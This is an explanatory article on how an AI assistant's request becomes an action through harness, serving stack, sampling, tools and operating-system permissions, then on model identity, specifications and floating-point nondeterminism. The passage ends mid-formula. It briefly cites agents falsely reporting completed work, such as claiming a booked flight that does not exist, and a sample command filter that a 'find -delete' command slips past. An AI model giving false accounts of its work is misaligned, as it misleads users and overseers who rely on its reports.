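# AI systems as computing artefacts: how hardware, software and permissions shape what a model does

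## How a request to an AI assistant becomes an action

An AI assistant is a computing system in which a language model produces text and ordinary software acts on that text. The model consists of weights, the billions of numbers that a developer sets by training, and an architecture, which specifies how to compute with them. The weights are stored as a file and do nothing until programs load them and run the arithmetic on hardware. The resulting text triggers an action only if another program treats it as a command.

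Suppose someone who maintains a web server opens a coding assistant in one application's folder and types "delete the log files older than 30 days". A log file is a program's running record of its own activity, and old ones fill up the disc. Within a few seconds, the request passes through a series of programs and the files are deleted. Most of these programs are not AI, and nearly all of them could have changed or prevented the result.

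### What the harness adds

A user's request goes first to the harness, the program around the model that builds its input, carries out its tool calls, manages its memory and determines when to stop. Many people call it a scaffold, and *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by Claude's developer, Anthropic, uses the two words as synonyms.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, takes apart the harness of Codex, a coding assistant from OpenAI. Before this harness appends what the user typed, it puts together a good deal of other text:

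- general instructions for the model
- a list of tools, meaning functions that software outside the model can run, each with a name, a description and the arguments it accepts
- a description of the sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files a command can change and whether it can reach the network
- the user's standing instructions, if there are any
- the current folder and the type of shell, the program that runs typed commands

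The current folder matters a lot because the request doesn't include the location of the log files. If the assistant were open in a different folder, the same eight words would probably lead it to delete different files. The sandbox description in the input is only text, and separate software has to enforce the limits it describes. In Codex, those limits cover only the harness's own shell tool. Tools that a user connects from elsewhere run outside this sandbox and need their own guardrails.

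The harness then sends the bundle to the provider's server. OpenAI's server sets the order of the main parts and adds a system message whose content OpenAI controls, so neither the user nor the harness determines everything that reaches the model. A server can also reject a request. According to Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*, the server returns an error if a harness tries to force the model to call a tool.

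### How the output takes shape

An accepted request goes to the serving stack, the hardware and software that run the model and turn its outputs into text. A tokeniser splits the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number, so the request to delete log files becomes a row of integers. Bolin describes tokens as "integers that index into the model's vocabulary", which is the fixed list of pieces the model works with.

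*Inside vLLM* (Gordic) follows such a row through vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program. A scheduler queues the request with other people's requests and picks which ones to process next. According to a handbook from the company Modular, the model then turns each token number into a vector (a list of numbers), passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and converts the last layer's result into one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. Some parts of each layer mix information between tokens, which is how "older than 30 days" can affect what follows "delete". This arithmetic uses the model's weights without changing them.

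Strictly speaking the model's own work ends with those scores. Another component of the serving stack, the sampler, turns them into probabilities and picks one token. Engineers call this sampling, and its best-known setting is temperature, which controls how far the choice leans towards the highest scores. Mistral's *Temperature*, a page from the French developer's documentation, gives the formula for the probability of token i:

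pᵢ = e^(yᵢ/T) / Σₖ e^(yₖ/T)

Here yᵢ is the token's raw score, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. Suppose the model is about to generate the first word of a command, and only three tokens have any real chance: `find` with a score of 2, `ls` with 1 and `rm` with 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. At 0.5 they become 87, 12 and just under 2 per cent, and at 2 they flatten to about 51, 31 and 19. On a Unix system, `ls` lists files, `rm` removes them, and `find` searches for them and can delete what it finds. In this example, a random draw therefore helps determine whether the assistant looks at the files before it deletes any.

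At a temperature of zero, vLLM always picks the highest-scoring token instead of sampling, although rounding and batching can still change the text. Mistral's page gives the example of asking a model to name the best mythical creature in one word. The answer is always "Dragon" at zero, but at 0.2 the token "Un" becomes possible, presumably as the start of "Unicorn".

Whoever runs the serving stack may prevent others from changing the temperature. According to OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many model providers, Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports temperature or two related sampling settings. The operator can also rule out tokens altogether. Gordic describes guided decoding, in which the serving program checks each possible next token against a grammar and sets the score of every forbidden token to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero. A model served under a grammar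 that allows only "Positive" and "Negative" could not write a deletion command, whatever its weights.

After each choice, the serving program adds the new token to the row and runs the model again. In the basic case that Gordic describes, the hardware reads all the weights from memory for each new token, so a command of twenty tokens takes about twenty passes. The process ends when the sampler picks a special end token, when the output contains a string the operator has listed as a stopping point, or when the output reaches its length limit. If it reaches that limit partway through a command, the command is incomplete. Finally, the serving program converts the numbers back into text.

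### From tool call to shell

For the log-file request, the output might contain a short remark to the user, and then a structured piece of text with the name of a tool, `bash`, and one argument:

`find . -name "*.log" -mtime +30 -delete`

Bash is a common shell. The dot stands for the current folder, and the rest deletes files whose names end in ".log" and that were last changed more than 30 days ago. Text of this kind is a tool call, which a model writes in a structured format to have the harness run a function. Developers train models to produce tool calls. Anthropic's *How tool use works* reports that the company optimised Claude on thousands of successful runs that used the exact format of its standard tools, and that Claude calls these tools more reliably than custom ones that do the same job.

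At this point every log file is still on the disc. According to the same Anthropic page, "the model never runs anything on its own". If a person pasted the same request into a chat window with no tools, the same command could appear on the screen, but nothing would happen to the files.

The name of the tool also affects where a command runs. Anthropic distinguishes tools that the customer's own software runs from tools that run on Anthropic's servers, such as web search and its code sandbox. A command sent to Anthropic's sandbox would search a machine that doesn't have the web server's logs. The execution environment is the place where a tool call takes effect, including its files, memory, time limits and network. In this example, it is the user's own server.

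The harness then decides whether to pass the command on. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, permission rules and small add-on programs called hooks control which tools may run and when the harness must ask the user first, according to Anthropic's *Tools reference*. If the user answers "no" to an approval prompt, the command does not run.

Some harnesses also check commands automatically, but these checks can be weaker than they appear. Anthropic's *Bash tool* gives developers a sample filter that permits nine commands, nearly all of which only read or print. The filter would block a plain `rm` command because `rm` is not on the list. `find` is on the list, presumably because people mostly use it to search, and the sample code examines only the first word and a few special symbols. The command above would therefore pass and delete the files. Anthropic's page calls the filter a tripwire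 for obvious mistakes and recommends a container or virtual machine, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer, as the real control. It also leaves the time limit to the harness, which can stop a command that runs too long.

### What the operating system checks

Once the harness passes the command to the shell, the rest is conventional computing. The shell starts `find`, which has its own definition of a file's age. The most common version, maintained by the free-software project GNU, counts age in whole 24-hour periods and rounds down. "+30" means more than 30 such periods, so a file has to be at least 31 days old to match. A log that last changed 30 days and 20 hours ago is therefore kept, even though it is older than 30 days in the ordinary sense.

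A model could plausibly answer the same request with different commands, and small differences between them can have larger effects. GNU's *Deleting Files* compares several ways to delete old files. In a traditional one, `find` prints the files' names and a second program, `xargs`, passes them to `rm`. By default, `xargs` treats a space as the end of a name, so it would pass on an old file named "march backup.log" as two names, "./march" and "backup.log". If the folder also held a "backup.log" from yesterday, `rm` would delete that file and leave the old one in place.

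For each matching file, `find` makes a separate request to the operating system, the software that manages the machine's hardware and decides what each program may do. On Linux, the usual operating system for web servers, this request is called `unlink`. Linux man-pages' *unlink(2)* lists the conditions for deletion. The operating system checks whether the user identity under which the program runs has write access to the folder that contains the file. Write access to the file itself does not matter. Even with access to the folder, the operating system will refuse the request if an administrator has marked the file as immutable or append-only, or if the file is on a read-only part of the disc. A further setting, common on shared folders, allows only the file's owner, the folder's owner and privileged programs to delete the file.

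These checks apply in the same way to a command that a model generated and a command that the user typed, if both run under the same identity. Each file gets its own check, so the job can succeed for forty files and fail for three.

Deleting a log file may not free disc space immediately. If another program still has the file open, `unlink` removes its name from the folder, but the contents stay on the disc until that program closes the file.

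### The result becomes new input

The harness appends the command's output to the earlier text, and the serving stack runs the model on the longer input. In Codex, the harness resends the entire conversation every time because each request to the server is independent of earlier ones. A model run in such a loop, with the results of its tool calls added to its next input, is an agent. The loop may include hundreds of tool calls, and if the text outgrows the context window (the maximum number of tokens a model can handle in one call), the harness has to replace it with shorter text.

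A successful `find` with `-delete` prints nothing, so the new input may contain an empty result, and the model might then generate "I've deleted the old log files." If the operating system blocks the deletion, the harness returns the error message, such as "Permission denied", as text. The model might then generate an apology, a question or another command that tries a different method. When an output contains no tool call, the harness shows it to the user and stops.

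The model generates its closing sentence as tokens, like the rest of its text, and that sentence can be wrong. *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript, which records everything the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. An assistant may say it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. For the log files, the outcome is the state of the files on the disc, which the user can check by listing the folder.

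### Who controls the layers

Different parties run these layers and update them on their own schedules. On 22 June 2026 OpenRouter began passing on a setting, which it had previously ignored, for how much effort newer Claude models should spend on a request. A user who had set it could have seen the same weights behave differently that day. After Claude Opus 4.7 stopped accepting the temperature setting, the harness of Cursor, another coding assistant, kept sending it through Amazon's Bedrock cloud service, which caused errors. Cursor acknowledged the bug as its own (*Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*, Cursor support forum).

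Other parts rarely change. The current version of Anthropic's shell tool dates from January 2025 and works with every current Claude model. The oldest of GNU's deletion commands would have worked on a Unix machine in 1979. The last column below gives typical rates of change, which vary between products.

| Layer | What it does | Who usually controls it | How often it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Computes a score for every possible next token | Developer | Weights stay fixed within a version; new versions arrive every few months |
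| Serving stack | Runs the model, samples tokens, ends the output | Developer or cloud provider | Often, sometimes with no change in the model's name |
| Harness | Builds the input, checks and carries out tool calls, returns results | Deploying company; user, through settings | With each software update or change of settings |
| Execution environment | Holds the files, memory and network connections that a tool call can affect | Deploying company or user; cloud provider for hosted tools | From session to session, and during a task |
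| Operating system | Allows or refuses each operation on files and devices | User or the deploying company's administrators | Basic functions over decades; permissions whenever an administrator edits them |

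## What the name of a model refers to

After OpenRouter's change to the effort setting, a user could have seen different behaviour from the same weights. Whether that user still had the same model depends on what the model's name refers to, and people use a name such as "Claude Opus 4.7" for several different things. Philosophers of computer science have worked on a similar question about ordinary programs, and their vocabulary partly applies to language models.

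### Specification, implementation and malfunction

*The Philosophy of Computer Science*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats a finished computing system as a technical artefact, meaning an object that people make to fulfil a function. A screwdriver, for example, has the function of turning screws, and its structure is a metal shaft with a handle. A computing artefact has more levels than a screwdriver, and the entry lists six, from somebody's intention down to the physical running of the machine. Three are enough for most purposes: a specification of what the artefact should do, a program that implements it, and a machine that runs the program.

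The manual for GNU's `find` specifies which files `-mtime +30` matches, the source code implements the rule, and the web server's processor carries it out. If `find -mtime +30` deleted a log from yesterday, that would be a malfunction, and an engineer would look for a fault in the code or the hardware. If it keeps a log that is 30 days and 20 hours old, that isn't a malfunction, because the program meets its specification, even though the specification isn't quite what the user wanted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Turing made a similar distinction in 1950 between errors of functioning, where a machine fails to execute its instructions, and errors of conclusion, where it executes them faithfully and still fails at its task.

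An artefact can malfunction only relative to a specification and the intention behind it. The entry gives the example of a phone app that filters out calls from call centres and then starts blocking people in the owner's phonebook. If an artefact's function were whatever it physically does, blocking those people would be a new function of the app, not a fault.

A text becomes a specification only when people treat it as one. Turner (2020), in *Computational Intention*, shows this with the greatest common divisor. A number z is the greatest common divisor of x and y if it divides both and no larger number does. With D(z, x) for "z divides x", the definition is:

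D(z, x) ∧ D(z, y) ∧ ∀w (D(w, x) ∧ D(w, y) → w ≤ z)

The greatest common divisor of 12 and 18 is 6. Suppose a program returns 3. A programmer who took the definition of greatest common divisor as the program's specification keeps the definition and repairs the program. Now suppose someone found the program on a scrap of paper, ran it a few times and guessed that it computes greatest common divisors. For this person the definition is a theory about the program, so when the program returns 3, they reject the theory and leave the program unchanged.

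### What a trained model is supposed to do

Much of an AI system has specifications in this ordinary sense. The architecture is a specification, so a serving program that multiplies two matrices incorrectly is malfunctioning. It is harder to say whether the weights have a specification, because training adjusts them until the outputs score well on some measure, and nobody writes down which command should follow the instruction "delete the log files older than 30 days".

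Training data can't serve as a model's specification, because it holds a finite number of examples, while a specification also covers inputs that nobody has collected. Agreement with those examples doesn't verify the model either, because training fits the model to them. Car-safety engineers faced the question of specification years before it came up for chatbots. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) gives the example of recognising a pedestrian, for which it is hard to say what a specification would look like. ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, nevertheless assumes that engineers have completely specified a component's safety requirements.

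The user's request might serve as the specification instead. *Specifications* (2024) distinguishes a statement specification, which describes what a task should accomplish, from a solution specification, which gives the information needed to check the result. Most tasks that people give to language models have ambiguous specifications, partly because people write them in natural language. The log-file request is fairly clear by these standards, but it still leaves open whether to delete an old log that another program is using.

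The closest thing to a specification is a developer's document describing how its models should behave. Anthropic calls its own a constitution. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the test report for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the later stages of training aimed at an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in that document. If the developer retrains the model when its outputs conflict with the document, the document serves as a specification in Turner's sense.

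Model specifications leave a lot undecided. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes how researchers generated over 300,000 scenarios that force a choice between values and collected responses from twelve leading models. They found principles that contradict each other and passages open to several readings. When the models disagreed strongly, responses violated the specification at 5 to 13 times the usual rate. If two principles conflict, every possible answer breaks one of them, and an engineer who calls the answer a malfunction still doesn't know what to repair.

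A company that deploys a model also writes its own instructions in the system prompt, and these can conflict with the developer's. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 complies more often than recent Claude models with system prompts that ask for seemingly harmless false statements. Such an output is correct under the deploying company's instructions but a fault under Anthropic's standard of honesty. Primiero describes the same difficulty with malware in *Design, Malfunction, Validity*, because an infected program complies with its altered design and so isn't malfunctioning by that design.

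Angius and Plebe (2023) conclude in *From Coding To Curing* that correctness is the wrong notion for deep learning. They argue that what a trained model does depends mostly on how people curated its data, and that one can judge the result only by how well it holds up in experiments. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) acknowledges that ordinary software rarely has a complete written specification either, but notes that people can supply one for tax software on demand, since a computed tax return is either right or wrong. Nobody can do that for a program that writes captions for photographs. An auditor can also read the code that tax software uses to work out the tax. When a language model works it out, there is no problem-specific program to inspect, as *Empirical Computation* (2025) points out.

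Rapaport (2019), in *Syntax, Semantics, and Computer Programs*, denies that programs need purposes. On that view, a model with no intended outputs can still be a good program, though people would have no standard for calling its outputs wrong.

Angius and Plebe seem right about most of what a chatbot writes, but their claim goes too far if it covers everything. "I've deleted the old log files" is wrong if the files are still on the disc, whichever of these documents we consult. It is much less clear whether a clumsy apology or an overcautious question is wrong. Anyone who says that a model malfunctioned should therefore be ready to say whose standard it failed. Descriptions such as "this model is cautious", however, are theories, and if the next thousand outputs are reckless, the description has to change.

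### Four meanings of one name

A name like "Claude Opus 4.7" can refer to any of the following:

- a mathematical function, which takes a row of tokens and gives a score for every possible next token
- a file of weights, which people can copy, steal or delete
- a running service, to which a harness sends requests and from which it gets text
- a product, with its system prompt, tools and safeguards, and possibly several services behind it

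Strictly, a model is the weights and the architecture together, because a file of numbers alone does not specify a computation. Similarly, Turner (2013) argues in *Programming Languages as Technical Artifacts* that the text of a program does not settle whether the program is correct, and that it needs a physical implementation to run.

Two different files can also compute the same function. If someone reorders the units inside a layer, along with their connections, many of the numbers in the file change places, but exact arithmetic would give the same scores as before. Is the reordered file a new model? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a parallel case, in which two programs compute addition with different code, one using Arabic numerals and the other Roman numerals. One proposal there is to choose a criterion of identity before asking whether the two are the same. Bisimulation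 is a strict criterion, which requires that each machine can match every step of the other. A looser one requires the match in only one direction. Neither criterion is right for all purposes, and the cases below need different ones.

### When is it the same model?

To save memory, operators often store weights at lower precision. Using 4 bits per number instead of 16, for example, reduces the number of distinct values from 65,536 to 16. The result is a different file that defines a slightly different function. The scores usually change only a little, but if `find` scores 1.52 and `ls` scores 1.50, a small change can reverse their order and lead to a different command. The next section reports measured effects.

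A copy of a model with rounded weights is the same model for someone who wants to know which training run it came from, but not for someone who needs to reproduce a text word for word. To find out whether an old test result still applies to the copy, somebody has to measure how far its outputs have drifted from the original's. Engineers can also treat the original as the copy's specification and count every large deviation as a fault in the copy, which gives them a usable notion of malfunction even though nobody wrote down the right outputs.

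A new system prompt changes only the input, not the file or the function, so "the same model" is strictly true, but the phrase can still mislead someone choosing a product. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on claude.ai, its chat website, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved how the model handled harmful requests, in both single exchanges and longer conversations. Testing without that prompt would have made the website look less safe than it was. A company that uses the same weights with its own prompt can't assume it will get the website's results.

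When a service routes requests between models, one name can refer to several sets of weights. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes how Claude Fable 5, released in June, automatically passes certain requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, including some on cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (training one model on another's outputs). A researcher who sends Fable 5 a hard biology question and gets a poor answer may therefore have tested Opus 4.8 rather than the weights of Fable 5.

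Routing also complicates the philosophical question of whom or what a user is talking to. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, proposes that it is a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than the abstract model or the hardware. On this view, the user has a single partner even when the service switches models halfway. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) defends a rival view on which the partner is one model running in one conversation, so the switch would introduce a second partner. Engineers don't need to settle this dispute as long as they log which model produced each reply.

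### Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. It called them "the same model, but with different levels of safeguards", as quoted in Thurrott's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. The system card describes them more exactly, as two configurations with identical weights. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has classifiers (separate programs that screen exchanges) to block risky requests in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of these safeguards for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. The same weights also power Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code for vulnerabilities, so one set of weights has at least three names.

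Fable and Mythos are the same model to a thief who copies the weights, because classifiers that run as separate programs aren't copied with the file. But the difference between them matters to a security researcher. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests in the card. It also reports that Fable 5.1's safeguards are more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5, and that they block some harmless work. A researcher with only general access could therefore find the newer, more capable weights less useful for some jobs than the older ones.

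Even "Mythos 5.1" doesn't have one fixed meaning. The card's summary describes it as having more permissive safeguards, while the section on evaluations describes it as having none. One test of running influence campaigns used a "helpful-only" variant, a version from the training process without any safeguards. Anthropic states in each section which configuration it tested, and a reader quoting a number from the card should include the configuration.

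### Model and system in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many different systems or applications. The definition excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market.

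An AI system, by contrast, is a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy and may adapt after deployment. It infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as content, recommendations or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. According to one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes before its articles, a model is an essential component of an AI system but needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become a system itself.

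On a natural reading, the weights behind Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one general-purpose model, and claude.ai and Claude Security are two systems built on it. The distinction matters because model providers and system providers have different duties. According to the system card, Anthropic Ireland is the provider of Anthropic's general-purpose models in the European Economic Area. A bank that built a customer-service assistant on Claude would be the provider of a system.

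The legal distinction doesn't match the four meanings exactly. Under the same recital, a provider can put a model on the market through a programming interface as well as by download, so a running service can count as a model. The definition of a model also depends on what it can competently do, which nobody can establish by looking at a file.

### Can anyone test a model?

To test a model, an evaluator has to choose a prompt, a sampling method and the machines to run it on, and for an agent also a harness and an execution environment. Every score therefore applies only to the configuration tested. Turner likewise observes that any run of his divisor program also tests the compilers, the operating system and the hardware. He accepts that people can speak of testing the program itself if they assume everything beneath it works correctly.

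That assumption is less useful for language models. A correct program for finding the greatest common divisor of 12 and 18 will return 6 whichever correct compiler is used. No prompt or harness is correct in this sense, and two sensible choices can produce different scores, so an evaluator has no neutral setting to assume. The strongest version of the argument implies that "this model scores 70 per cent" is always shorthand for a longer statement about a system.

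People often infer a thing's general properties from its behaviour in particular cases. A chemist calls salt soluble after seeing particular samples dissolve in particular glasses of water. If a trait persists when evaluators change the prompts, the harness and the company serving the model, the weights are the most plausible common cause. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* offers some evidence of this kind. Across its many scenarios, models from different families differed systematically in which values they prioritised, so an accident of wording is unlikely to explain the differences. This evidence doesn't fully isolate the weights, because a developer may also control the serving stack and any hidden system message for its whole family of models. Running openly published weights on several companies' servers would be a cleaner test.

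The reply succeeds, at least for traits that evaluators have checked in this way. On this view, a statement about a model is a theory in Turner's sense, which covers a range of configurations and has to be revised if one of them behaves differently. One configuration in which a model does something is enough to show that it can, but showing that it can't would require ruling out every prompt, harness and tool that anyone might add, including those that nobody has built yet.

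## Why the same weights can write different text

The same weights and the same input often produce different text from one run to the next, even at a temperature of zero, where the sampler always takes the highest-scoring token. The scores come from billions of additions and multiplications on rounded numbers, and the rounding depends on the hardware, the software and the number of other people using the server. Most of the differences are harmless, but faults in the serving stack can make a model's answers much worse, and a test score may not show it.

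### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store a model's numbers in floating point, a binary form of scientific notation in which each number has a sign, an exponent and a fixed number of significant digits. FP32 uses 32 bits per number. BF16 and FP16 both use 16 but divide them differently. BF16 uses eight bits for the exponent and seven for the digits, while FP16 uses five and ten, so BF16 covers a wider range of sizes less precisely. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring numbers are about 0.0078 apart in BF16, 0.001 in FP16 and 0.0000001 in FP32. Any value in between is rounded to the nearest available number.

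Because of this rounding, the order in which numbers are added can change their total. For example, the exact sum of 1.0, 0.0016 and 0.0027 is 1.0043. In BF16, 1.0 plus 0.0016 rounds back to 1.0, because 0.0016 is less than half a step. Adding 0.0027 leaves the total at 1.0 for the same reason. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is slightly more than half a step, so adding 1.0 then rounds up to 1.0078. Both answers are off by roughly 0.004. FP16 also gives two answers, 1.0049 and 1.0039, but in FP32 the two orders agree to at least six decimal places.

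Longer sums have more possible orders. In a September 2025 post, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab shuffled eight numbers 10,000 times and added them up after each shuffle. The exact sum is zero, but they got 102 different answers, all extremely close to zero. A single token's score in a language model is a sum of thousands of products, and it depends on many other sums in earlier layers.

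### How a near-tie becomes a different text

Rounding errors matter most when two tokens have nearly equal probabilities. One model, run twice on the same prompt, gave the top two tokens probabilities of 49.75 and 43.91 per cent in one run, and 46.65 and 46.64 per cent in the other. By the temperature formula, the first pair corresponds to scores only 0.125 apart. Neighbouring BF16 numbers from 16 to 32 are also 0.125 apart, so if the scores were in that range, a single rounding step would be enough to explain the difference between the runs.

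Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, set out exactly when a change of this kind makes the sampler pick another token. Let a be the leading token and b a rival, with scores z_a and z_b, and let δ_a and δ_b be the amounts by which a different way of rounding changes those scores. The rival overtakes the leader if

δ_b − δ_a > z_a − z_b

The rival overtakes the leader only if it gains more than the leader's original lead. Suppose again that `find` scores 1.52 and `ls` scores 1.50. If other hardware lowers the score of `find` by 0.01 and raises that of `ls` by 0.015, then `ls` gains 0.025 and overtakes `find`. On TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, Du and colleagues measured a typical change of about 0.026 per score between BF16 and FP16. Changes of that size can reverse a lead of 0.02 but not a lead of 5.

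One changed token can change everything after it, because the serving program adds each chosen token to the input for the next. If `ls` replaces `find`, the assistant lists the files before deleting any, the harness appends that list, and the model computes the rest from different text. In most of the models Du and colleagues compared, the first difference typically came 34 to 50 tokens into the answer. Digits were eight times over-represented among the changed tokens, so these differences can affect arithmetic.

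### Why other people's requests matter

Most language models run on graphics processors (GPUs), chips with many cores that calculate in parallel. Some GPU operations depend on which core finishes first, but according to Thinking Machines Lab, the computation that produces a model's scores normally contains none of them. The lab multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times, and every result matched to the last bit. This is evidence against a common explanation for varying answers, which is that the cores finish in an unpredictable order and the chip adds up their results as they arrive.

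The post blames batching instead. To use the chip efficiently, a server runs several people's requests through the model together, and the number it runs at once is the batch size. This affects the arithmetic in four steps:

1. Each operation runs as a kernel, a small program for the GPU. With a large batch, the kernel can hand every core whole rows of numbers, so that one core does each sum from start to finish.
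2. With a small batch there are fewer rows than cores. To keep the spare cores busy, the kernel splits each row's sum into parts, shares them out and adds the partial totals at the end.
3. Splitting the sum changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding.
4. The batch size depends on how many other requests the server is handling, which a user can neither see nor control.

A kernel is batch-invariant if it gives each request the same result, to the last bit, whatever the batch size. Most kernels aren't. The server is still deterministic in the sense that replaying every user's requests in the same batches would produce the same outputs. But a user who sends the same request twice can get different answers, because the batch size depends on how much traffic other users send. None of their text leaks into the answer. Servers that use ordinary processors or TPUs, Google's AI chips,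 have the same problem.

Thinking Machines Lab asked Alibaba's large open-weight model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab switched to batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. This was one prompt on one model, but it is good evidence for the explanation because replacing the kernels removed all the variation.

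### Making the output repeatable

The fix is to keep the order of addition the same at every batch size. Only three kinds of operation need it, since the rest work on one number at a time and have no sum to reorder. Normalisation, which rescales a vector, is the easiest to fix. Each core always processes a whole row, even if a small batch leaves some cores idle. For matrix multiplication, engineers compile one version of the kernel and use it at every size. In Thinking Machines Lab's tests, this was about 20 per cent slower than chip maker Nvidia's standard library.

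Attention, the operation that mixes information between tokens, is harder to repair. During generation, the model processes one new token at a time and compares it with all the text so far, so the work has to be split up to run quickly. Standard kernels set the number of parts to fill the chip, so 1,000 earlier tokens might be split into four parts of 250. The repaired kernel instead fixes the size of each part, for example at 256 tokens, which gives three full parts and one of 232. The boundaries then fall in the same places however busy the server is.

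The order of addition can also change because servers keep the results for earlier tokens in a store called the KV cache. If a kernel works in blocks of 32 and treats stored and new tokens separately, 80 stored tokens take up three blocks and 48 new ones take up two. The same 128 tokens processed together need only four blocks, so the numbers are added in a different order. The fix is to put the stored and new tokens into one layout before the kernel starts.

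In a speed test with a smaller Qwen model on one GPU, the standard version of the serving program vLLM produced 1,000 short answers in 26 seconds. The first repeatable version took 55 seconds, and one with a better attention kernel took 42, about 60 per cent longer than the standard version. Thinking Machines Lab had done little to optimise the kernels, so these figures probably overstate the long-run slowdown. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) reports that SGLang, another open-source serving program, has since built in the same fix.

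Someone who wants a holiday itinerary has little reason to accept the drawbacks of exact reproducibility, but an auditor who has to reproduce a logged answer does, and a developer training a model may. In reinforcement learning, one program generates answers with the current weights and another adjusts the weights based on how good the answers were. If the two programs round numbers differently, the adjustment uses slightly wrong probabilities. When Thinking Machines Lab used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen model on mathematics problems, the model's reward collapsed partway through. It did not collapse when the researchers added a statistical correction, or when they made the two programs' arithmetic identical. The serving stack can therefore affect the weights during training as well as the text a finished model produces.

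### Changing the number format or the chips

Batch-invariant kernels make one setup repeatable, but two different setups can still produce different text. Developers usually publish a single file of weights, and the serving program converts it to the number format the operator chooses, so one copy of a service may run in BF16 and another in FP16. Du and colleagues compared these formats at temperature zero on the same GPU. Repeated runs in one format matched exactly, but 49 to 100 per cent of answers differed between formats, depending on the model and benchmark.

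Whether the answers differed depended far more on how close the top two tokens were than on how much rounding error had built up. TinyLlama answered 59 of 100 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark differently in the two formats. At the first point of difference, the top token typically led the second by only about 0.00001, and in 30 cases the two were exactly tied. On the 41 problems where the answers matched, the typical lead was 5.9. The error accumulated in the layers was about the same size in both groups.

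Du and colleagues therefore had the serving program repeat the model's last operation in FP32 whenever the top token's lead over the second falls below 0.001, which happens at about one step in a hundred. This operation turns the final vector into token scores. The share of identical answers rose from 41 to 63 per cent on GSM8K and by 25 points on two coding benchmarks, and answers took less than 4 per cent longer.

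Repeating more of the calculation in FP32 did not help. When the program repeated the last operation at every step, agreement was 60 per cent and the run used about two and a half times the normal computing resources. When it also repeated the preceding normalisation, agreement fell to 44 per cent. The researchers attribute this to the extra recalculation disturbing steps where the formats would have agreed, since each disturbance can start a new divergence. Running the whole model in FP32, including the weights, produced identical answers every time but needs about twice the memory.

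The remedy had no effect at batch sizes of eight or more, and busy services use large batches. When every layer ran in FP8, an even coarser format with eight bits per number, it raised agreement by only one percentage point. It may suit an auditor who replays single requests, but operators of busy services still have to keep the whole setup unchanged if they need exact repeats.

The type and number of GPUs also affect the output, especially for reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. One such model is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which has seven billion weights. In BF16, its accuracy on the 30 competition problems of AIME'24 had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points, or about three problems, across 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. In FP32, the standard deviation was zero. On medium-difficulty coding problems, the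 standard deviations in BF16 were 2.3 and 2.1 points for two reasoning models, and 1.4 and 0.7 for two ordinary models of similar size.

### Random scatter and systematic shift

A change in the text doesn't always change whether the answer is correct. When Qwen2.5-3B wrote programs for HumanEval, a coding benchmark, only 26 per cent of its answers were identical in BF16 and FP16, but 98 per cent of the programs had the same outcome when Du and colleagues ran them. The same model's results on GSM8K were less stable. It solved 27 of 100 problems in BF16 and 28 in FP16, but it solved nine of them only in BF16 and ten only in FP16, so 19 answers switched between right and wrong. A stronger model, Llama-3.2-3B, solved 66 per cent of the problems, and only 2 per cent of its answers switched.

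Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Level Metrics Attenuate Non-Determinism*, report similar behaviour in diffusion language models, which fill in masked text over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. They ran one such model, LLaDA, in BF16, FP16 and INT8, a format that stores numbers as eight-bit integers. Its accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, averaged 73.5 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.06 points across the formats. Individual answers varied more than that suggests. On a science question about what is likely in regions where winds usually blow from the ocean to the shore, the model answered "frequent hurricanes" in INT8 and "cold temperatures" in the other two formats. The correct answer is heavier rainfall, so all three answers scored zero and the difference between them did not affect the model's overall score.

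Some of these differences would disappear from an average over enough runs, and others would not. A simple formula separates them:

measured score = s + b + e

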